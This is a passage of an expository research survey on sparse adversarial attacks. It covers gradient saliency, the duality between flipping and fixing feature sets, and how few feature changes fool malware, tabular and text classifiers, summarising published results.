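A gradient saliency map shows how strongly the classifier's output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. People often use these maps to explain predictions, but the maps don't necessarily show where a sparse attack would succeed. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested the gradient's predictions directly while developing GRS.

The test stopped a search partway through and scored every unchanged pixel that the attack could add. For a colour value x with gradient g, the predicted fall in the margin is the larger of −g(1 − x), from raising the value to 1, and gx, from lowering it to 0. A pixel's score is the sum of these falls over its three colours.

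Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the margin's gradients for them are −0.3, 0.1 and −0.2. Raising red to 1 should lower the margin by 0.24, lowering green to 0 should lower it by 0.05, and raising blue to 1 should lower it by 0.02, so the pixel's score is the total, 0.31. For a pixel that the attack has already changed, a similar calculation predicts how much the margin would recover if the attack restored the original colours.

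The researchers then made each of these changes and measured its true effect on the margin, using images that were kept out of the main evaluation and that the search had not yet flipped. The table gives the rank correlation between the predicted and true effects shortly before step 1,000. A correlation of 1 would mean that the gradient ranked the pixels in exactly the right order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

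| Classifiers | Pixels to add | Pixels to restore |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, normally trained | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained (five) | 0.22 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained (four) | 0.11 to 0.27 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10, sparse-trained (two) | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |
| ImageNet, normally trained | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet, L∞-trained (four) | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |

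On ImageNet, the gradient is nearly useless or misleading for choosing new pixels but fairly good at showing which of the changed pixels matter least. This is probably because the gradient misses units that only a large change would switch on, as with the MNIST network's threshold filters. Once the attack has changed the pixel, those units are on and the gradient includes them.

The next table shows the unchanged pixels with the top 0.1% of scores, which are the ones a saliency map would highlight. That is about 50 pixels per image on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. A negative number means that the change helps the attack.

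| Classifier | Predicted change in margin | True change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-18, L∞-trained | −0.074 | +0.020 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, L∞-trained, model F | −0.079 | +0.053 |
| CIFAR-10 PreAct ResNet-18, L∞-trained | −0.461 | −0.072 |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, L2-trained | −0.564 | −0.110 |

On the two ImageNet networks, changing a top-ranked pixel hinders the attack on average. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, it helps the attack, but by at most a fifth of the predicted amount. On the ImageNet networks, a few pixels also score far above the rest, so a saliency map would draw attention to the pixels whose scores are least reliable.

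Some top-ranked pixels must be helpful, even though the group is not helpful on average. On the ImageNet ResNet-18, the measurements imply that a swap has a 19.8% chance of helping if the gradient strongly guides which pixel to restore and the new pixel is random, and a 23.5% chance if the gradient strongly guides both choices. Over a complete search, however, following the ranking this closely weakened the attack on both networks used for the comparison, because the search kept proposing the same few pixels.

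The researchers also compared the effect of each swap with the summed effects of its two parts, adding one pixel and restoring another. The correlation was between 0.95 and 1.00 on every classifier. So at these points in the search, the gradient seems to fail mainly because one pixel's colour changes so much, not because pixels interact in complicated ways.

These measurements were taken partway through a search, whereas a saliency map is normally computed on the original image. The closest test on original images is GreedyPixel, which ranks the pixels once. On the normally trained ImageNet ResNet-50, it did far worse than Sparse-RS's random search, partly because GreedyPixel never revises a choice. Still, together with the measurements, this result suggests that a gradient saliency map is a poor guide to which pixels can flip a prediction.

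### Sets that flip a prediction and sets that fix it

Attacks and explanations are exactly linked, but the link involves all possible attacks on an image, not just one. A set of features is a flipping set if changing only those features can change the prediction. A fixing set is one whose current values guarantee the prediction whatever values the other features take, which makes it a strict kind of explanation.

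Suppose a classifier has three features, A, B and C, each 0 or 1, and outputs "cat" if A is 1 and at least one of B and C is 1. When all three are 1, an attacker can flip the prediction by changing A alone or by changing both B and C. {A} and {B, C} are the minimal flipping sets because dropping a feature from either set leaves the prediction unchanged. The minimal fixing sets are {A, B} and {A, C}. If A and B stay at 1, for example, the output is "cat" whatever C is.

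| Minimal flipping sets | Minimal fixing sets |
|---|---|
| {A} | {A, B} |
| {B, C} | {A, C} |

Every flipping set shares at least one feature with every fixing set. Sets with this property are called hitting sets, and in this example each column lists exactly the minimal hitting sets of the other. *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) proves a duality of this kind between explanations and adversarial examples. Its theorem concerns combinations of values that guarantee a label for any input.

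For a single input, the proof is short. A set of features fixes the prediction exactly when the features outside it can't flip the prediction, so it must contain at least one feature from every flipping set. By the same reasoning, a set can flip the prediction exactly when the features outside it don't fix the prediction, so it must contain at least one feature from every fixing set.

A successful sparse attack therefore limits the possible explanations, because every fixing set must include at least one of the changed pixels. If changing one pixel is enough to flip the prediction, that pixel belongs to every fixing set. Based on estimates from Vargas and Su's random baseline, a fixing set for an image that one pixel can flip needs at least 50 pixels on average for LeNet and 32 for the ResNet.

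Fixing sets can be much larger than that. In the linear classifier with 3,072 equal weights, changing any 193 features could flip the prediction on a mid-grey image. A fixing set can therefore leave out at most 192 features and must contain at least 2,880. An explanation that includes 94% of the image is correct but not very informative. It is this large because the prediction must hold for every possible value of the remaining features, even values that make the image look nothing like a photograph.

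### Small sets of pixels that are enough for a confident answer

A weaker kind of explanation keeps a few pixels and masks the rest with a fixed value. In *Overinterpretation Reveals Image Classification Model Pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched for these pixels by repeatedly masking the ones that contributed least to the network's confidence. On CIFAR-10, networks still made confident predictions with 95% of the image masked, leaving about 51 of the 1,024 pixels. People couldn't make out any meaningful features in the remaining pixels.

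New networks trained only on these small sets of pixels still reached high accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, so the pixels contain patterns that predict the labels in the dataset. Part of that accuracy may come from the selection itself, because an earlier network chose which pixels to keep, and their positions may reveal its prediction.

The masking test uses only one value for the other 973 pixels, so the 51 pixels that suffice under it aren't a fixing set. If they were, no attack on the other pixels could succeed. The two approaches also single out different pixels. On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues found that pixels near the border were enough to train and test a classifier, while SparseFool's changes seemed to gather around animals' heads. A researcher who had only the attack's results could easily miss how much information the border contains.

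### From attacked pixels to the pixels a classifier uses

The three-feature example shows that an attack can badly mislead us about which features the classifier uses to separate classes. Suppose that A is 1 in every training image. The classifier then separates cats from other images using only B and C, yet the smallest attack changes A. A also belongs to every fixing set, even though it never made a difference to how a training image was classified. Changing A breaks the prediction only because the attacker gives it a value it never had in training.

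The same can happen with photographs. GRS uses only extreme colours, and a lone pixel with such a colour is rare in a photograph, so training does little to make the network handle it well. If that pixel flips the prediction, the network is sensitive to an extreme colour there, but the pixel's original colour may have contributed nothing to the label.

Limiting the size of each change reduces this problem. On 100 ImageNet images, raising the limit above about 25 brightness steps per value barely reduced the number of pixels *SparseFool* needed to change, so its attacks don't depend on extreme colours. But SparseFool tends to change more pixels than necessary, and a better attack might make more use of the full range.

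An attack can also miss some of the pixels that the classifier uses. The linear classifier with equal weights uses every pixel equally, but a successful attack on the mid-grey image changes only 65, and any other 65 would work as well. Researchers sometimes choose the pixels in advance, as Shamir and colleagues did with the 11 pixels in their attack on a handwritten 7.

If changing a background pixel flips a prediction, the object's pixels alone don't guarantee the label. Wang and colleagues found such a pixel for 18.2% of the images on VGG-16. Comparing regions can also show where a classifier is more sensitive, as long as the regions are equally large and searched equally thoroughly. The evidence so far suggests that CIFAR-10 networks are more sensitive to changes on the object than in the background.

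A researcher could test whether a classifier normally uses the attacked pixels by replacing them with ordinary values, such as the average of their neighbours, and measuring how far its confidence in the original label falls. Replacing random pixels on the same object would provide a baseline. If confidence fell further when the attacked pixels were replaced, that would be evidence that they had supported the label before the attack.

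## Does the same brittleness appear in malware, tabular and text classifiers?

Malware classifiers are at least as brittle as image classifiers. Changing a median of four features out of 10,000 is enough to make an undefended Android malware detector classify a malicious app as benign. Text classifiers can fail when a single character changes. The evidence for tabular classifiers is weaker because the main benchmark limits the total size of a change rather than the number of columns it affects.

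### Why changes have to be counted

A malware detector usually receives a list of yes-or-no features of a program, such as whether it asks to use the camera, each recorded as 1 or 0. The smallest possible change to a feature is 1, so an L∞ limit of 8/255 permits no changes and a limit of 1 permits every change. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, reject the L∞ distance for this reason and count changed features instead. For yes-or-no features, the L0 and L1 distances are equal.

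Categories and words have the same property. A loan table may have a column for employment type with the values "employed", "self-employed" and "retired". Software usually gives each value its own feature, which is 1 if the value applies and 0 if not (one-hot encoding). A dense attack that changed these features by up to 0.03 could produce an applicant who is 97% employed and 3% retired, which is not a valid entry.

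The encoding also affects the number of changed features, since replacing one category with another changes two features. The Adult dataset in *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) has 14 columns but 105 features after encoding.

Attacks designed for images often produce fractional values that need rounding. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) ran Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack on an Android malware detector and compared three ways of rounding its output. With the better of the two usual methods, the attack succeeded only 49% of the time, because many of its changes were small fractions. It succeeded every time with a third method, which applied the largest changes first and stopped as soon as the detector accepted the app.

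### Twenty additions to an Android app

Grosse and colleagues used DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps with 545,333 yes-or-no features. The 5,560 malicious apps have only 62 of these features each, on average. They trained networks with one to four hidden layers to recognise malware, then attacked the malicious apps that each network detected.

The attack could only add features, because removing one might stop the app from working. The added features had to come from the manifest, a file in which an app declares its components and permissions, and there could be no more than 20 of them. A quarter of malicious apps have 83 features or more, so adding 20 keeps a typical malicious app within the normal range.

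Under these rules, the attack succeeded on 35% to 84% of the malware, depending on the network, with an average of 10.5 to 17.8 additions. The paper's text gives 50% as the lowest rate, but its table includes three networks below that. Against the standard network, which had two layers of 200 neurons, the attack succeeded on 63% to 78% of the malware. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) summarises the team's results as a success rate of more than 63%. The attack used the gradient to pick one feature at a time and never revisited a choice, so a more thorough search might have succeeded more often.

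Grosse and colleagues also tried giving the network fewer features, hoping to leave the attacker fewer to exploit. This usually made the network easier to fool. When they kept only the manifest features, the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. One possible reason is that each remaining feature had more influence on the result. Another is that the attacker could now add any feature the network used.

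### Spreading the weights of a linear detector

In a linear detector, researchers can measure and control how concentrated the influence is. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) did this in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* with Drebin, the detector that gave the collection its name. Drebin adds up the weights of an app's features and flags the app if the total exceeds a threshold. They kept the 10,000 most informative features and set the threshold so that Drebin flagged 1% of harmless apps.

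Their alternative, Sec-SVM, is the same kind of linear classifier, but its training keeps every weight between a lower and an upper bound. Like the penalty on the largest weight in the team's tests on spam and PDF files, the bounds prevent any weight from being large, so no single change can lower the score by much. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the standard detector and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

When the attacker knew the detector completely, two changes reduced the standard detector's detection rate to 60%, while Sec-SVM took 15 changes to fall to the same rate. The paper calls this about a tenfold improvement, though 15 is 7.5 times two. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected only slightly less malware than the standard detector.

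In the standard detector, the feature that the attack changed most often held only 0.25% of the total weight. That is 25 times the average share, but far below the 6.3% that a single feature needed to flip the prediction in the linear image example. A small share is enough here because an app has only a few dozen of the 10,000 features, so its score is the sum of only those weights, and the attacker can add a feature with a large negative weight from the thousands that the app lacks.

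None of the most frequently added features appeared in more than 3.5% of the malicious apps, so the detector had learned to treat them as strong signs of a harmless app.

Against Sec-SVM, the attack tended to remove features rather than add them. Training had bounded the weights that count towards "harmless" more tightly than those that count towards "malicious". An attacker who can only add features can lower the score only through the "harmless" weights, so a defender who expects such an attacker needs to limit those weights most.

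Evenly distributed weights have a drawback, because the detector has to rely on many features, some of them redundant. They also can't stop an attacker who changes a very large number of features. Demontis and colleagues found that such changes could make a malicious app's feature list almost identical to a harmless one's. No classifier can separate two apps with the same list, so the remedy is to choose features that are harder to change.

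Spreading influence may also help nonlinear detectors. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) points out that changing only a few features is very unlikely to affect every tree in a decision-tree ensemble.

### Do even attributions predict robustness?

A nonlinear detector has no fixed weight for each feature, so Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020) used attributions, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the decision about a particular app. In *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, they tested whether the detector is harder to fool on apps whose attributions are spread more evenly across features.

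They calculated attributions in three ways. The simplest is the gradient itself. The second multiplies the gradient by the feature's value, so features that the app lacks get zero. The third, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from an empty feature list to the app's list and multiplies the result by the feature's value. For a linear detector, the second and third methods give the same results.

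To measure robustness, they attacked each app with a growing number of added features and averaged e^(−loss) over these attacks. An app scores close to 1 if the detector still assigns a high probability to it being malicious. They tested apps from two datasets, DREBIN (2010 to 2012) and Tesseract (2014 to 2016). The table shows the correlation between an app's robustness and the evenness of its attributions under Integrated Gradients.

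| Detector | DREBIN | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Standard linear SVM | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Logistic regression | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Sec-SVM | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| SVM with a curved boundary | 0.89 | 0.88 |

All the correlations are positive, but for every detector they are weaker on the newer apps. The result for ridge regression on Tesseract is too weak to rely on. The paper's text reports p-values below 0.01 for every detector, but its table gives only "below 0.1" for this result.

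The plain gradient was not a reliable measure of how hard an app is to disguise. A linear detector has the same gradient for every app, so the gradient can't distinguish between them. For the nonlinear SVM, the evenness of the gradient had almost no correlation with robustness on DREBIN (0.04) and a strong negative correlation on Tesseract (−0.78).

It is unclear why the other two methods work, because they assign zero to every feature the app lacks, and those are the features this attack adds. One possible explanation is that an app with many suspicious features has both even attributions and a high initial score, which takes more additions to bring down. Comparing apps with equal initial scores would show whether evenness matters on its own.

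### Newer detectors

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested a plain neural network and seven defended detectors on MalScan, a collection of 23,196 Android apps, using 10,000 features. Their attack, σ-binary, adapts σ-zero to yes-or-no features. The table gives the share of malicious apps that fooled each of four detectors.

| Detector | Up to 10 changes | Up to 50 changes | No limit | Median changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
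| Undefended network | 94.8% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| Trained on one type of attack | 51.4% | 92.0% | 99.5% | 10 |
| PAD-SMA | 36.3% | 89.8% | 94.6% | 13 |
| Trained on a mixture of attacks | 23.3% | 65.2% | 96.6% | 30 |

(PAD-SMA combines adversarial training with a second model that flags suspicious inputs. The median covers successful attacks only.)

Four other detectors that flag suspicious inputs but had no adversarial training did about as badly as the undefended network. Up to ten changes fooled them on 91% to 97% of the malicious apps, and the median was again four changes. Adversarial training raised the median by a factor of 2.5 to 7.5. It also raised the share of harmless apps that the detector flagged, from 3.1% for the undefended network to between 6.5% and 10.4%.

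As with images, weak attacks made the defence PAD-SMA look much stronger than it was. In an earlier evaluation, it kept its accuracy above 83% against 15 gradient attacks with no limit on the number of changes. Against σ-binary, also without a limit, it caught only about 5% of the malware.

PAD-SMA also shows why an attack has to target the whole defence. When σ-binary targeted only the main classifier and not the second model, it got past the complete system on just 3.3% of the apps.

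### From a feature list to a working program

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked only the feature lists and did not build altered apps. This matters more for software than for images, because an image file already contains the numbers that the classifier receives, so changing them produces a new image. A malware detector extracts its features from a program, and no formula turns an altered feature list back into a program.

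*Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) points out that some feature lists may not correspond to any working program. Even when a suitable program exists, the edit that adds one feature may add or remove others. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) introduced the term "side-effect features" for these extra changes. It also set out conditions for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to make the edit, the program must behave as before and look plausible, and the edit must survive any processing before classification.

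Side effects can help or hinder the attacker. *PAD* (2023), which introduced PAD-SMA, reports preliminary tests in which side effects did not noticeably weaken attacks on a refined version of the Drebin features. It also cites experiments in which attackers evaded malware scanners despite using an approximate translation from features to programs.

The smallest change that fools a classifier on feature lists can be smaller than any that works on a real program, because the altered list may not belong to any working program. It can't be larger, because every altered program has a feature list. A median of four changes on feature lists therefore doesn't prove that an attacker could disguise a typical malicious app by changing four of its features. One edit to a program may also change several features, so the number of edits can differ from the number of changed features.

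The gap is smaller when the attack can only add entries to the manifest, as in the tests by Grosse and colleagues. Demontis and colleagues explain that removing features is much harder than adding them and may break the app. They also say that making many changes to the code is risky, even if all of them are additions. Melis and colleagues note that a detector could make additions harder by ignoring code that never runs, which would force attackers to alter code that the app uses.

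### Tables: units, fixed columns and rules

The columns of a table often have different units, such as dollars for income and years for age. Distances like L2 and L∞ therefore depend on how the researcher rescales the columns. The L0 distance doesn't, but it treats a one-dollar change in income the same as a 40-year change in age. It also ignores how hard each column is to change, although an applicant can restate the purpose of a loan far more easily than alter a credit history.

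*TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) also accounts for columns that attackers can't change. In its loan dataset, the lender controls 19 features, which stay fixed. In its network traffic dataset, attackers can change 432 of the 756 features.

The other property is that columns must be consistent with one another. In the benchmark's phishing dataset, the host name can't be longer than the web address, and an address that contains "http" must contain a slash. Suppose an address has 40 characters, 15 of them in the host name, and a classifier's output would change if the host name had 45. Changing only that column would produce an impossible row, so the attacker must also increase the total length, and the smallest valid change involves two columns instead of one.

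Simonetto and colleagues tested five types of neural network on five tasks, using an attack that combines a gradient method with a genetic search. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the five networks.

| Task | Accuracy before the attack | Robust accuracy, normally trained | Robust accuracy, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | 66–70% | 0–54% | 0–70% |
| Phishing addresses | 93–94% | 9–58% | 56–92% |
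| Survival in intensive care | 72–80% | 5–61% | 45–67% |
| Botnet traffic | 95–98% | 0–95% | 0–97% |
| Windows malware | 93–99% | 93–97% | 92–99% |

(The accuracy before the attack is for the normally trained networks.)

Networks that are almost equally accurate without an attack can differ greatly under one. On botnet traffic, two networks kept all of their 95.3% accuracy, while another fell from 96.0% to zero. Adversarial training usually helped, but on loan data it reduced two networks' accuracy to 16% and zero even without an attack.

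The attack had an L2 limit of 0.5, so these results don't show how many columns it needed to change. The limit may also explain why the malware classifiers look almost unbreakable. If features range from 0 to 1, flipping a yes-or-no feature is a step of length 1 and replacing one category with another is a step of 1.41, both over the limit. The malware dataset includes many features for whether a program uses a particular library or system function, and the attack may not have been able to change any of them. Android detectors fail after a few such changes, so a test that counts changes could give a very different result.

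The benchmark also compared attacks that follow the rules for valid rows with attacks that ignore them. For normally trained networks, Simonetto and colleagues found no relation between robustness to the two kinds of attack. They conclude that testing with attacks that ignore the rules overestimates robustness. The benchmark counts an invalid row as a failed attack, so an attack that ignores the rules can fail where one that follows them would succeed. If invalid rows did count, the best attack without rules would be at least as successful as the best attack with them, because rules can only reduce an attacker's options.

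*TabAttackBench* (He et al.) counts changed features across 11 datasets and four types of classifier. However, all five of its attacks come from image research, and none tries to change as few features as possible. The simplest, the fast gradient sign method, changes every feature whose gradient isn't zero. A high count from such an attack doesn't mean that the classifier resists sparse changes.

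Their benchmark also measures each change relative to how much the column normally varies. This resembles the σ-map for images, which permits larger changes where the picture has more texture. But a person can read every value in a table, and He and colleagues note that any change may be easy to spot.

Running a sparse attack on the *TabularBench* classifiers, once with the rules and once without, would show how many columns an attacker needs to change and how much the rules help. The smallest tables would need separate treatment. One dataset used by He and colleagues has only five columns, so changing one alters a fifth of the input.

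Changing a value in a table may also change the correct answer. A phishing address is still a phishing address after the attacker shortens it, but if a loan applicant really earns more, the risk of default may be lower, and a classifier may be right to change its answer.

### Text: one character or one word

*HotFlip* (2017, conference version 2018) showed that changing a single character can flip the prediction of a neural network that reads text one character at a time. The method represents each character as a one-hot list, so replacing "a" with "e" changes the entry for "a" from 1 to 0 and the entry for "e" from 0 to 1. The predicted rise in the classifier's error is the error's gradient for the "e" entry minus its gradient for the "a" entry.

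One gradient calculation therefore ranks every possible replacement at every position. *White-to-Black* (2019) explains that *HotFlip* changes several characters by keeping a short list of the best combinations so far and extending each one at the next step. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), the method can also insert and delete characters and works on whole words.

The ranking is only an estimate. A step from one letter to another always has an L2 length of 1.41, which may be too large for the gradient to predict the result well, as it is when a sparse attack turns a dark pixel white.

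When very few changes are allowed, a tester can try every possibility instead of using the gradient. A text of 100 letters has 2,500 possible single-letter replacements, and trying them all proves whether any flips the prediction. Two replacements give about 3.1 million possibilities, which are still feasible to test on a fast classifier. A sentence of 20 words has about 600,000 single-word replacements if the vocabulary contains 30,000 words. For images, even the best verifiers struggle with changes to five or six pixels on small networks.

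It is harder to check that an edit preserves a text's meaning. Changing one letter turns "The food is not good" into "The food is now good", so a sentiment classifier should change its answer. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) therefore requires the one-word replacement to flip the prediction while keeping the sentence fluent and similar in meaning to the original.

That paper defines one measure of how capable a particular word is of flipping predictions and another of how well a classifier resists single-word changes. The first is a direct test for concentrated influence. If the same few words could flip the predictions for many different sentences, they would act like the most heavily weighted features of a linear detector.

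### What carries over from images

The clearest similarity is that a few changes are enough to cause a misclassification. For an undefended Android malware detector, the measured median is four changes. If an app's 10,000 features were independent, the concentration bound for a classifier with a 1% error would be about 300 changes. Real features are not independent, so the bound doesn't apply, but these detectors are clearly far more fragile than it would require.

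The evidence that a few features hold most of the influence is stronger for malware than for images, where a low pixel count may only reflect sensitivity to extreme colours. When researchers limited the weights in the malware detector Drebin, while keeping the same apps and features, it withstood several times as many changes.

Extreme values can't be the cause of brittleness in malware detection, because an added app feature has the value 1, which is ordinary, though the combination of features may be unusual. The attacker also has far fewer values to choose from, since a yes-or-no feature has one alternative value and a colour pixel has more than 16 million.

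The order of app permissions or table columns is arbitrary, so these inputs have no natural counterpart to an adversarial patch. Words in a text do have an order, and an attacker can insert a phrase as a block.

The criteria for an acceptable change also differ. A disguised malicious app must still work, an altered row must obey the table's rules, and an altered sentence must keep its meaning. Additions that don't change an app's behaviour don't change its correct label either, so malware is a cleaner test than handwritten digits, where changing 25 pixels may produce a different digit.
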